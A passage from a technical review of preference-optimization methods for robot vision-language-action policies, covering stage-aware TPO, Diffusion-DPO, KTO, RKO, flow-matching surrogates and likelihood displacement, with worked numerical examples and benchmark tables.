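The costs are also imperfect measures of quality. Hovering near the object lowers the arm's average distance to it, so a hesitant reach can have a lower cost than a steady one. A steady reach from 20 cm to the edge of a 3 cm zone averages 11.5 cm, while the same reach with an equally long pause at 5 cm averages about 8 cm. The two attempts also need only share an instruction, so part of the cost difference may reflect where the object was at the start.

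### Where the gain arises

Xu and colleagues compared stage-aware TPO with their own run of GRAPE's whole-trajectory loss, using the same pairs.

| Average success | Whole-trajectory TPO | Stage-aware TPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 43.9% | 51.6% | 7.7 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 18.0% | 20.8% | 2.8 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 53.6% | 60.5% | 6.9 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 22.6% | 27.7% | 5.1 |

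Each of the four tasks had 300 trials, so the sampling error of these gains is about 2 points, and only the 2.8-point gain could easily be due to chance. Over two thirds of OpenVLA's gain on SimplerEnv comes from stacking one cube on another, where its success rate rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. On the other three tasks, its success rate rose by 3 points on average. The gain for π0.5 is spread more evenly across the tasks.

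To find where the gain arises, Xu and colleagues measured how often the robot completed each stage of cube stacking and of standing a peg upright once it had completed the stage before. Stage-aware TPO improved most on grasping and on the final stage, placing the cube or turning the peg upright. Across all four SimplerEnv tasks, the two models improved in different ways. OpenVLA grasped the object in 83% of attempts after stage-aware TPO and 72% after whole-trajectory TPO, while the share of grasps that led to success hardly changed (62% and 61%). For π0.5, the grasp rate stayed at 79–80%, but the share of grasps that led to success rose from 68% to 76%.

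If the cost term has the wrong sign or almost no effect, the most likely explanation for the gain is the averaging. Xu and colleagues' whole-trajectory loss gives every action in an attempt the same weight. Equation (17) averages within each stage and then across stages, so actions in short stages count for more. In an attempt with 24 steps of reaching, 6 of grasping, 20 of transport and 10 of placing, and while the log-ratios are small, each grasping action has 2.5 times the weight it has in the whole-trajectory loss. Each placing action has 1.5 times the weight, each reaching action 0.63 times and each transport action 0.75 times. Grasping and placing are often brief and precise, so this reweighting would help in the stages where the gains appeared. A whole-trajectory loss with Equation (17)'s per-action weights would test this explanation, but Xu and colleagues did not run one.

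### Why step-wise DPO did worse

If smaller units helped in general, comparing single steps should work better still. But GRAPE's step-wise DPO baseline fell behind TPO on SimplerEnv, and Zhang and colleagues found the same on LIBERO and on the real robot:

| Average success | SFT | Step-wise DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 29.5% | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| LIBERO | 74.7% | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| Real robot, 30 tasks | 32.3% | 39.3% | 50.3% |

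Step-wise DPO improved on SFT in all three settings, but its gains were only 27% to 39% as large as TPO's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to step-wise noise, which is plausible because a single step rarely has a visible outcome to judge it by.

An invented example shows how the best unit for assigning a preference depends on the mistake. Suppose a labelling rule scores each of 100 steps with random error, and the better attempt's true advantage adds up to 10. The error in the score difference has a standard deviation of 1 for a single step and √n for n steps. The table gives the chance that the rule picks the better attempt.

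| Steps compared | Advantage spread over all 100 steps | Advantage confined to 10 placing steps |
|---|---|---|
| One placing step | 54% | 84% |
| The 10 placing steps | 62% | 99.9% |
| The whole attempt | 84% | 84% |

When one attempt is slightly better than the other throughout, only a comparison of the whole attempts gives a reliable label, but if the advantage comes from the placing, the placing stage is by far the best unit to label. The reaching stages then don't really differ, so a label on them would be random.

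Zhang and colleagues' finding does not contradict a gain from stages, because stages are long enough to have detectable results, such as a lifted cube. The comparisons also differ in their baselines. Xu and colleagues use a weak one, an averaged loss on fixed Octo rollouts, which performs worse than SFT with π0.5. Stage-aware TPO may therefore be correcting a fault in the averaged loss that GRAPE's version of the loss doesn't have. Nobody has yet compared stage-aware TPO with a summed whole-trajectory loss on the same fresh data.

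There is also a condition on what the label should compare. In an environment where actions determine what follows, adding up the per-step rewards from the previous section over a segment from step $s$ to step $e$ gives

$$\beta \sum_{t=s}^{e} \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = \sum_{t=s}^{e} r_t + V(h_{e+1}) - V(h_s) \qquad (19)$$

with $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The better segment is the one with the larger right-hand side, that is, the one that earned more reward and improved the robot's prospects more, given where it began. A label based on the final outcome ignores this and ranks two equally good reaches. A label based on distance to the goal can penalise a sensible recovery because it began from a bad position. Segments that start from the same state avoid the second problem, because $V(h_s)$ cancels.

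### Comparing actions from the same state

The chunk pairs in *NORA-1.5* start from the same observation. Hung and colleagues kept the chunk pair as the unit of comparison and varied only the preference label. Depending on the label, success on SimplerEnv's matched protocol ranged from just below SFT to well above it. On the real robot, preference training reduced the average number of chunks needed to grasp the target from 9.7 to 7.0, and the robot's movements had fewer pauses and zigzags.

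*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of single states with whole trajectories. When the policy makes a mistake on a real two-armed robot, an operator rewinds the arms to a point just before it. The operator puts the objects back using the earlier camera image, shown in a headset, and then demonstrates the correct motion. The failed and corrected segments start from the same state, and the operator's choice of rewind point marks where the mistake began.

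The two paths separate after that point, and states on the failed path have no recorded good action. Wu and colleagues construct one by smoothly connecting each state to a nearby part of the corrected path. For states on the corrected path, they set the winner and loser to the same action, so the comparison contributes no gradient and training relies on imitation there. The method never uses good actions from before the mistake as losers.

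They compared this with a trajectory version that sums the surrogate log-ratios over each path and puts them into the same loss. After three rounds on four tasks, including USB insertion and packing a pencil case, the per-state version had the higher success rate every time:

| Average over four tasks | Imitating the corrections | Trajectory pairs | Per-state pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 88.3% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
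| π0.5 | 90.3% | 92.3% | 96.5% |

The gains over trajectory pairs range from 3 to 7 points on single tasks, with three training runs per result and 100 trials per run. This is stronger evidence than Xu and colleagues' simulated results, but the per-state and trajectory versions differ in more than the unit of comparison. The per-state version also learns from the constructed actions, and the trajectory version skipped some states to save memory. The two-pass calculation described in the previous section would have made skipping them unnecessary.

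### Finding the mistake without an operator

Several 2026 methods try to locate the mistake automatically. *FAR* (2026) trains a critic, a network that rates actions, to identify the action chunks that probably caused a failure. It samples alternatives to each chunk from the diffusion policy and keeps those that differ from the failed chunk by more than the average. The policy then trains on the resulting pairs for ten steps, which takes a few seconds, and the robot tries again with the objects where the failure left them. *AVERT-VLN* (2026), a method for robots that navigate by written directions, traces a failure back to the last checkpoint that a monitor judged correct. It builds a preference pair there and includes only the tokens of the faulty decision in the loss. Both methods depend on a learned judge, so the preference label is wrong if the judge misidentifies the mistake.

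Labels on whole attempts can also show where a mistake occurs if there are enough attempts to compare. *REDIRECT* (2026) looks for the point where problematic demonstrations separate from normal ones, such as when a robot tips over a cup as it lets go. It then uses imitation instead of a preference loss to train the policy towards a normal continuation from that point. With 1% of the compute of full training, average success in simulation rose from 68.2% to 90.3%. This closed 89% of the gap to a policy trained only on clean data, while ordinary fine-tuning with the same compute closed 22%.

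Labeling smaller units doesn't always give better results, even when the labels come from the same source. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares quality labels on whole episodes with labels on chunks, using three VLAs and two scoring rules. Episode labels gave higher success in five of six settings when the label was an extra input to the model, but chunk labels did better in four, with one tie, when the labels were used to choose which data to keep. These methods don't use preference pairs, but the results show that the best unit also depends on how training uses the label.

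For some preferences, no single stage contains the mistake. *Logic-VLA* (2026) trains π0.5 to follow requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as the robot visiting one place before another. Each movement can be correct even when the order is wrong, so the method samples windows from across the two attempts and combines the windows' scores before comparing the attempts.

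## Preference losses for diffusion and flow-matching policies

The losses in the previous sections all contain a log-ratio, which for OpenVLA is computed from sums of token log-probabilities. Diffusion and flow-matching policies have no such sums, so RAPL, RoDiF and FlowPRO train them on preferences by replacing the log-ratio with a computable quantity.

### Why the log-ratio is out of reach

Under a diffusion policy, the density of a chunk $a$ is the total over all the denoising paths $a^K, \dots, a^1$ that can end in it. Each step draws from a Gaussian, so the density of a single path is a simple product, but the total is an integral:

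$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \int \pi(a^K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)\; da^1 \cdots da^K, \qquad a^0 = a \qquad (20)$$

Evaluating this integral at every training step is infeasible. We can estimate it from one sampled path, but Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* that the gradient then has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

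### Denoising error in place of log-probability

Wallace and colleagues got round the problem for image generators in 2023. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, uses the variational bound, a lower bound on the log-probability that also justifies ordinary diffusion training. The bound avoids the search for paths that lead to $a$ and needs only the denoising error from ordinary training. With $a^k$ now standing for $a$ plus known noise $\varepsilon$ at level $k$,

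$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = C(a) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(o, a^k, k) \rVert^2 + G_\theta(a) \qquad (21)$$

Neither $C(a)$ nor the weights $w_k$ depend on the network. The gap $G_\theta(a)$ measures how much the paths made by adding noise to $a$ differ from the paths by which the policy would reach $a$. The gap is never negative, so leaving it out gives the lower bound.

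Now define the change in denoising error since preference training began:

$$d_\theta(a) = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(o, a^k, k) \rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(o, a^k, k) \rVert^2 \qquad (22)$$

It is negative if the trained policy denoises $a$ better than the reference does. Writing (21) for both policies and subtracting removes $C(a)$:

$$\rho_\theta(a) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[d_\theta(a)\big] + G_\theta(a) - G_{\text{ref}}(a) \qquad (23)$$

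Diffusion-DPO drops the two gaps, weights all noise levels equally and draws one level at random for each pair. With the remaining constants absorbed into $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,d_\theta(a_w) - d_\theta(a_l)\,]\big) \qquad (24)$$

Wallace and colleagues derived it differently, by applying the KL penalty in (2) to whole denoising paths instead of finished images, as Gu, Wang and colleagues recount in *Diffusion-RPO* (2024). The method quickly became popular, and the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as a basis for open image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.

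Here is an invented pair of chunks, with $\beta = 1$ and errors summed over all coordinates.

| | Reference error | Error after training | $d_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, winner | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Case 1, loser | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| Case 2, winner | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Case 2, loser | 4.2 | 5.7 | +1.5 |

In case 1 the argument of $\sigma$ is $-(-0.4 - 0.6) = 1$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. The argument is also 1 in case 2, so the loss is the same, even though the policy reproduces the winner less well than before.

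The bound justifies lowering the winner's error in (24), but not raising the loser's. Lowering the winner's error raises a lower bound on the winner's log-probability. Raising the loser's error lowers the corresponding bound for the loser, but the loser's actual log-probability can stay the same while $G_\theta$ grows. Training may therefore make the network worse at denoising a bad action without making the robot much less likely to perform it.

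Vatsa and colleagues object that variational approximations bias the estimate. RoDiF avoids them by summing the $K$ Gaussian log-ratios along a policy's own denoising path. The sum is exact for the path but not for the action chunk. Only actions that the policy generated have such a path, so the sum can't be computed for human demonstrations. RoDiF is also less exact when the labels rank whole trajectories, because it compares step $t$ of the winner with step $t$ of the loser. The two robots are usually in different situations by then, so their normalising constants no longer cancel.

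### KTO, RPO and RKO in one notation

The variants are easier to compare in terms of the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(a) = -\beta\, d_\theta(a)$, which is positive if the policy has become better at denoising $a$. The Diffusion-DPO loss for a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(a_w) - \hat r_\theta(a_l))$.

Diffusion-KTO, from Li and colleagues, carries KTO over to diffusion models. With $q = +1$ for a good chunk and $q = -1$ for a bad one, the loss is

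$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\; \sigma\big(q\,[\,\hat r_\theta(a) - z_0\,]\big) \qquad (25)$$

The reference point $z_0$ serves the same purpose as in Xia and colleagues' loss (8) for action tokens, but here it is multiplied by $\beta$ and clipped at zero.

Besides needing simpler labels than DPO, the KTO loss in (25) keeps training on the good chunk after the policy has learned to avoid the bad one. Suppose the bad chunk's implicit reward has dropped to −5 while the good chunk's is still 0. DPO then gives the whole pair a weight of $\sigma(-5)$, or about 0.007, so the policy barely trains on the good chunk. Under KTO with $z_0 = 0$, the slope for the bad chunk is about as small, but the slope for the good chunk is still at its maximum of 0.25.

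Li and colleagues saw a related effect in a toy experiment with two-dimensional data. They pretrained a small diffusion model on one cloud of points, then fine-tuned it with a second cloud labelled desirable and a third labelled undesirable. With the log-sigmoid that DPO uses, the model avoided the undesirable points so strongly that it also drifted away from the desirable ones. The plain sigmoid in (25) gave the best compromise. In image generation, people preferred Diffusion-KTO's output to Diffusion-DPO's in 69% of comparisons.

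Relative preference optimization (RPO) keeps the pairwise loss but compares each winner with every loser in the training batch. In the diffusion version by Gu and colleagues, winner $i$ contributes

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_j \omega_{ij} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(a_w^i) - \hat r_\theta(a_l^j)\big), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-(1-\cos(f_i, f_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{-(1-\cos(f_i, f_m))/\tau}} \qquad (26)$$

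where $f$ is an encoder's output, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature. For images the encoder also receives the prompt, while for robots it summarises the camera view. With $\tau = 0.15$ and two losers whose similarities to the winner are 0.95 and 0.65, the weights are 88% and 12%.

RPO gets many more comparisons from the same data, but it violates the condition behind (5), because actions from two different scenes have different normalising constants. Putting most of the weight on similar-looking scenes reduces the resulting error but doesn't remove it.

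RKO, by Moletta and colleagues, applies RPO's weights to KTO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RKO}} = -\frac{\sum_b v_b\, \sigma\big(q_b[\,\hat r_\theta(a_b) - z_0\,]\big)}{\sum_b v_b}, \qquad v_b = \begin{cases} 1 + \max_j \omega_{bj} & \text{if } b \text{ is a winner} \\ \sum_i \omega_{ib} & \text{if } b \text{ is a loser} \end{cases} \qquad (27)$$

after rescaling the weights to a mean of 1. The purpose is to concentrate training on winners and losers that look alike, while isolated examples keep roughly the weight they have under KTO.

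The weights don't quite do this, because each $\omega_{ij}$ measures how close a loser is to the winner relative to the other losers in the batch. A winner with losers at distances of 0.05 and 0.35 therefore gets the same weight as one with losers at 0.60 and 0.90, even though the second winner resembles neither of its losers.

The signs in (25) to (27) follow the two image papers. Training on the KTO and RKO losses as Moletta and colleagues print them would raise the denoising error of the wanted demonstrations. Their robots learned the wanted folds, so the mistake is almost certainly in the text, not the code.

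### The cloth-folding study

DeformPAM, a 2024 method for long tasks with deformable objects, combined a diffusion policy with DPO. Moletta and colleagues describe its aim as learning from less data rather than following individual taste. Their own February 2026 study addresses taste in three folding tasks (trousers, sleeves and T-shirts), with three styles for each, all on real robots.

The reference policy is first trained on 100 demonstrations of one folding style. For each combination, preference training then uses 60 wanted demonstrations of a second style and 60 unwanted demonstrations of the third, all with the same garment. The styles then swap roles. Scores are based on correct picks and places, with 1 for a complete fold. The table averages scores over the three styles, with ten runs per style and method.

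| Training | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine | Combinations better than plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

Scores varied a lot from run to run. For the first trousers style, RKO scored 0.910 with a standard deviation of 0.166, against 0.701 ± 0.377 for plain training. For the third style, RKO scored 0.620 ± 0.367 and plain training scored 0.453 ± 0.416. With ten runs each, neither difference is strong evidence on its own.

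The nine comparisons are stronger evidence when taken together. RKO's average gain is 0.13, with a sampling error of about 0.05, and if the two methods were equally good, RKO would win all nine comparisons only once in 512 tries. RKO's lead over KTO is 0.03, which is smaller than its sampling error. DPO did no better than plain training overall.

These results come from 450 of the study's 1,170 runs. The other 720 match a second experiment, which varied the number of wanted demonstrations from 20 to 95 for one trousers style and one sleeves style. RKO almost always beat plain training, but it was the worst method on trousers with only 20 demonstrations. A version without the similarity weights did consistently worse than full RKO, which is some evidence that the weights help despite the oddity described above. Moletta and colleagues count a score of at least 0.75 as a success and estimate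 the probability that RKO is better than plain training at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves. They treat this as evidence of reliability, though I would call the 70% figure weak evidence.

My main doubt is about the baseline. A preference-trained policy had learned from 220 demonstrations of the garment: 100 through its reference policy, 60 wanted and 60 unwanted. The plain policy was trained on the 60 wanted ones, starting from a model pretrained on "a separate folding task". Moletta and colleagues sometimes use "task" to mean a style, so this could be another style of folding the same garment or a different garment. If it was a different garment, the plain policy had far less relevant experience. They report that this pretraining gave no significant boost, as one would expect if the task was not very relevant.

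DPO had the same 220 demonstrations and gained nothing on average, so the extra data can't be the whole explanation and the choice of loss matters. The study doesn't show that preference training beats imitation, because it doesn't include a comparison with plain imitation of the 60 wanted demonstrations starting from the same reference policy.

Gu and colleagues' image experiments are one reason to make that comparison. They taught image models new styles, such as Van Gogh's, and measured how far the generated images were from the wanted ones, so lower scores are better. Starting from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model untrained on the style, imitation reached 15.3, RPO 42.2 and DPO 91.8. After a first stage of imitation, RPO reached 13.3, a second stage of imitation 14.7 and DPO 47.5. RPO could refine a style the model already had, while DPO made the result worse, and neither came close to imitation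 at teaching a new style. The folding policies started in the same position as the untrained image model, yet KTO and RKO beat imitation there. Either KTO's loss works much better on an unfamiliar style, as the calculation with an implicit reward of −5 suggests it might, or the folding baseline was too weak.

### The surrogate for flow-matching policies

Flow-matching policies need a different error but the same trick. The surrogate log-probability that Liu uses in *CrossVLA* averages the negative velocity error over four points on the straight line from noise to chunk:

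$$\log \tilde\pi_\theta(a \mid o) = -\frac{1}{4} \sum_{\tau} \lVert v_\theta(a^\tau, \tau, o) - (a - \omega) \rVert^2, \qquad \tau \in \{0.125,\, 0.375,\, 0.625,\, 0.875\} \qquad (28)$$

plus a small random shift of the time points. The trained and reference policies receive the same noise, so most of the randomness drops out of the log-ratio. Putting (28) into (5) gives a loss usually called Flow-DPO, which other researchers first applied to video generation.

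The surrogate has become standard. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the loss in the same form, and *ALOE* (2026) uses the negative flow-matching error as a log-likelihood to train π0.5 by reinforcement learning without preference pairs.

The bound connecting this error to the log-probability has a prefactor, which Liu acknowledges and absorbs into $\beta$. This would be harmless if the prefactor were constant, but Liu's varies with $\tau$ and with the distance between the noise and the chunk. A standard result for diffusion models also implies a weight that varies with $\tau$. On a straight path, an error in the velocity corresponds to an error $\tau$ times as large in the estimated noise, and the variational bound weights the squared velocity error by $\tau/(1-\tau)$. At Liu's four time points, this weight rises from 0.14 to 7, a factor of 49.

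The difference can change the sign of the log-ratio. Suppose that training has lowered the winner's error for nearly pure noise and raised it slightly for a nearly finished chunk:

| Time $\tau$ | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the winner's error | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.075 |
| Weight in the bound | 0.14 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 7 | |
| Weighted change | −0.06 | 0 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.16 |

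According to (28), the winner has become more probable, but the bound has moved in the opposite direction. Errors late in the path concern the fine details of a motion, so equal weights make the surrogate less sensitive to the millimetre-scale errors that decide whether a plug fits a socket. The argument for equal weights is that the bound's weights grow without limit as $\tau$ approaches 1, so in practice late errors would outweigh errors in the coarse shape of the motion, which is often what the preference is about.

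Even the weighted bound isn't the policy's log-probability. It describes a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, whereas π0.5 adds noise only at the start. The exact density also depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the action space, which no term in (28) measures.

Liu doesn't compare the surrogate with the exact density, though this would be feasible on a small policy with about a dozen coordinates per chunk. The LIBERO results can't show whether the surrogate is a good substitute either, because π0.5 had so little room to improve there.

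The scale of the error matters too, as it did for whole trajectories. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DEFLECT*, sum the squared errors over the chunk and warn that averaging them would divide the argument of $\sigma$ by 350 for π0.5 on LIBERO, where a chunk has 50 actions of 7 coordinates. Their $\beta$ of 1 would have to become 350 to compensate. Liu calls (28) a mean squared error but writes it as a sum, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the code averages, a fall of 0.01 in the winner's error and an equal rise in the loser's give an argument of only 0.002. The sigmoid is nearly linear there, so the loss keeps rewarding a higher error on the loser at almost the same rate. Published values of $\beta$ range from 0.1 for *CrossVLA*, through 10 to 20 for the folding policies, to 5,000 for Diffusion-KTO on images, but they can't be meaningfully compared without knowing how each paper scales the error.

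### Two losses that keep an imitation term

Two 2026 methods for flow-matching VLAs combine the preference loss with continued imitation of good actions.

DEFLECT addresses the delay that arises because a robot often keeps moving while the model computes the next action chunk, which leaves the chunk based on an outdated observation. Recorded demonstrations include the later observations, so Zhu and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy to generate two chunks from the same starting noise, one from the current observation and one from an observation one to four steps later. They label the second chunk the winner. The loss scores both chunks on the older observation, since the robot will have only that one in use. Scoring both on the same observation also makes the normalising constants cancel. Because the labels depend on timestamps rather than outcomes, some winners may be no better than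 their losers.

The experiments include a test that many preference papers skip, which is to imitate the winners without comparing them to anything. These are LIBERO success rates for GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, with 2,000 episodes per delay:

| Delay in control steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 92.3% | 84.9% | 69.3% | 50.4% | 74.2% |
| More SFT on the demonstrations | 91.7% | 85.4% | 75.6% | 62.3% | 78.7% |
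| The same, plus imitation of the winners | 95.2% | 90.1% | 80.6% | 65.8% | 82.9% |
| DEFLECT | 93.6% | 91.1% | 85.3% | 73.1% | 85.8% |

DEFLECT adds 11.6 percentage points on average. Imitating the winning chunks accounts for 8.7 of these, and comparing them with losing chunks adds the other 2.9. The comparison helps mostly at long delays. It adds 7.4 points at a four-step delay, about five times the sampling error, but at one step imitation alone works slightly better. This makes sense because the two chunks are nearly the same when the delay is short, so the preference carries little information. DEFLECT added 0.7 points to π0.5, which had already been trained to handle delays and averaged 95.5%.

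FlowPRO's loss also limits how far the policy can move. Wu and colleagues define the implicit reward through the velocity error, as in Flow-DPO, and train on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\!\!\sum_{\hat r \in \{\hat r_w, \hat r_l\}}\!\! \big[\log \sigma(\hat r) + \log\sigma(-\hat r)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \ell_\theta(a_w) \qquad (29)$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of winner and loser, and $\ell_\theta(a_w)$ is the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winning chunk. The middle term, the proximal regularizer, is smallest when an implicit reward is zero and grows in both directions. It gives the preference part of the loss a finite optimum. If training could set the two rewards freely and $\lambda$ were zero, they would settle at about +0.76 and −0.76, which corresponds to 82% confidence in the winner. Under (24) they would drift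 apart for ever.

Wu and colleagues ablated the loss on one real task, packing cosmetics, after a single round of training. In the unfamiliar starting conditions, the objects were in regions that the SFT data never covered.

| Terms in the loss | Familiar starts | Unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| Preference and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Preference and regularizer | 88% | 81% |
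| All three | 94% | 91% |
| Preference only (Flow-DPO) | 13% | 5% |

The full loss improved on imitation alone by 4 points on familiar starts and 16 on unfamiliar ones, where the robot is more likely to enter states that only the failed attempts cover. Without the regularizer, combining imitation with the preference term was slightly worse than imitation alone, and using only the preference term made the policy nearly useless.

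## Over-optimization and loss of pretrained skills

When Wu and colleagues trained their packing policy on the preference term alone, it succeeded in only 13% of familiar trials. The loss can keep falling during such a collapse because (5) depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose training moves the winner's log-ratio to −2 and the loser's to −6. The gap is 4, so the argument of $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.513, even though the winner is only $e^{-2} \approx 14\%$ as likely as before.

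Log-ratios of +1 and −3 have the same gap, so they have the same loss. The table shows both outcomes for a hypothetical case where the reference policy chooses the winner 30% of the time and the loser 20%.

| | Reference policy | Winner +1, loser −3 | Winner −2, loser −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the winner | 30% | 82% | 4% |
| Probability of the loser | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Probability of everything else | 50% | 17% | 96% |
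| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

In *CrossVLA*, Liu cites a falling loss and a growing gap between chosen and rejected chunks as signs of stable training, but both signs would appear with either outcome in the table. Moletta and colleagues even chose their folding checkpoints by the size of this gap.

Preference optimization can lower success even on tasks that the training data cover. When Xia and colleagues applied TPO to π0-FAST, success dropped from 68% to 48% on the coffee task and from 64% to 52% on stacking. Xu and colleagues' version of GRAPE's loss also left π0.5 with lower success than its SFT starting point. A fall in the winners' probabilities is one possible cause, but neither group reports those probabilities.

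### Where the lost probability goes

The preferred action $w$ could not lose probability if the policy stored a separate score $u_k$ for every action $k$ in every situation. For a token-based policy, $\log \pi(w) - \log \pi(l) = u_w - u_l$, where $l$ is the rejected action, so a gradient step would raise $u_w$, lower $u_l$ and leave the other scores unchanged.

A real network computes all the scores from shared features $h$, as $u_k = v_k \cdot h$, where $v_k$ is the output vector of token $k$. A step of size $\eta$ on the features moves $h$ in the direction $v_w - v_l$ and changes every score:

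$$\Delta u_k = \eta\, v_k \cdot (v_w - v_l) \qquad (30)$$

Suppose the winner and loser have similar vectors, $(1,\, 0.1)$ and $(1,\, -0.1)$, and a third token has the vector $(-1,\, 1)$. With $\eta = 1$, their scores change by +0.02, −0.02 and +0.2. If their initial probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the winner's log-probability falls by about 0.027 and the loser's by about 0.067. The gap between them grows as intended, but the probability they both lose goes to the third token, which appears in no pair.

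Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analysed this mechanism in language models and named the effect likelihood displacement. Even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, the preferred word's probability fell by 21 to 96 percentage points at its lowest point. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers also lose probability on test data, and *ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for vision-language models.

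Razin and colleagues found that likelihood displacement is worst when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly. This is worrying for robots because a good grasp and a near miss may differ by one bin in one dimension. The lost probability may shift to harmless actions, such as the next bin or another valid route around an obstacle, or to a motion that no demonstrator made.

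Such a motion does more damage than an odd word in a sentence because it changes the next camera image. If one action in 100 is like this, 63% of 100-step attempts contain at least one. The arm may then be in a position that neither the demonstrations nor the preference pairs cover, which makes the next action less reliable too. Moletta and colleagues traced most of their folding failures to unfamiliar states, often after a slightly wrong gripper orientation or first action. These failures were more pronounced for the DPO and plain diffusion policies, although the paper gives no counts.

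The effect of displacement also depends on how the policy picks its actions. If it always takes the most probable token, displacement has no effect until another token becomes the most probable, but if it samples, as OpenVLA did in Liu's tests, any displaced probability can change the robot's actions.

### Reverse and forward KL penalties

The penalty in (2) should prevent this. It is a reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the new policy's behaviours. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$, averages over the reference policy's behaviours instead. Take the robot that can push a T-shaped block by going round it on the left or on the right:

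| Policy | Left | Right | Unfamiliar motion | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Gives up one route | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| Keeps both routes but often strays | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Reverse KL penalizes a policy lightly for giving up one route and heavily for straying into unfamiliar motions. Forward KL does the opposite, and its penalty grows without limit as the probability of taking the right-hand route approaches zero. Reverse KL therefore looks like the better protection against unfamiliar motions.

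However, DPO never computes this penalty. The penalty helps determine the ideal policy in (3), but the loss in (5) evaluates log-ratios only on the winners and losers in the recorded pairs. A motion that appears in no pair adds nothing to the loss, no matter how often the policy would choose it.

### FKPD

Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, add a forward penalty that does act on the trained policy. Their method, FKPD, first trains a diffusion policy by imitation on unlabelled data $\mathcal{D}$ and then trains it on preference pairs. The penalty splits into two parts:

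$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta] \qquad (31)$$

The forward KL penalty has two parts, and only the second depends on the trained weights. Since the reference policy imitates the original data $\mathcal{D}$, Shan and colleagues estimate the second part on $\mathcal{D}$, where it is the ordinary imitation loss. The penalty thus trains the policy to keep imitating $\mathcal{D}$.

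Let $e_\theta(y)$ be the denoising error on a segment of behaviour $y$ and $\bar e_\theta$ its average over $\mathcal{D}$. Without an additive constant that they set to zero in the main experiments, the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FKPD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(-\rho\,[\,e_\theta(y_w) - e_\theta(y_l) + \mu\,\bar e_\theta\,]\big) \qquad (32)$$

with $\rho$ in the role of $\beta$ and $\mu$ as the weight of the imitation term. The errors stand alone, without subtraction of the reference policy's errors, because the derivation replaces the reverse KL penalty with a reward for randomness.

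The weight $\mu$ has a simple interpretation. The segments in the pairs come from $\mathcal{D}$, and each pair has one winner and one loser, so on average $\bar e_\theta$ is half the sum of their errors. The bracket then becomes

$$\Big(1+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)\,e_\theta(y_w) - \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)\,e_\theta(y_l) \qquad (33)$$

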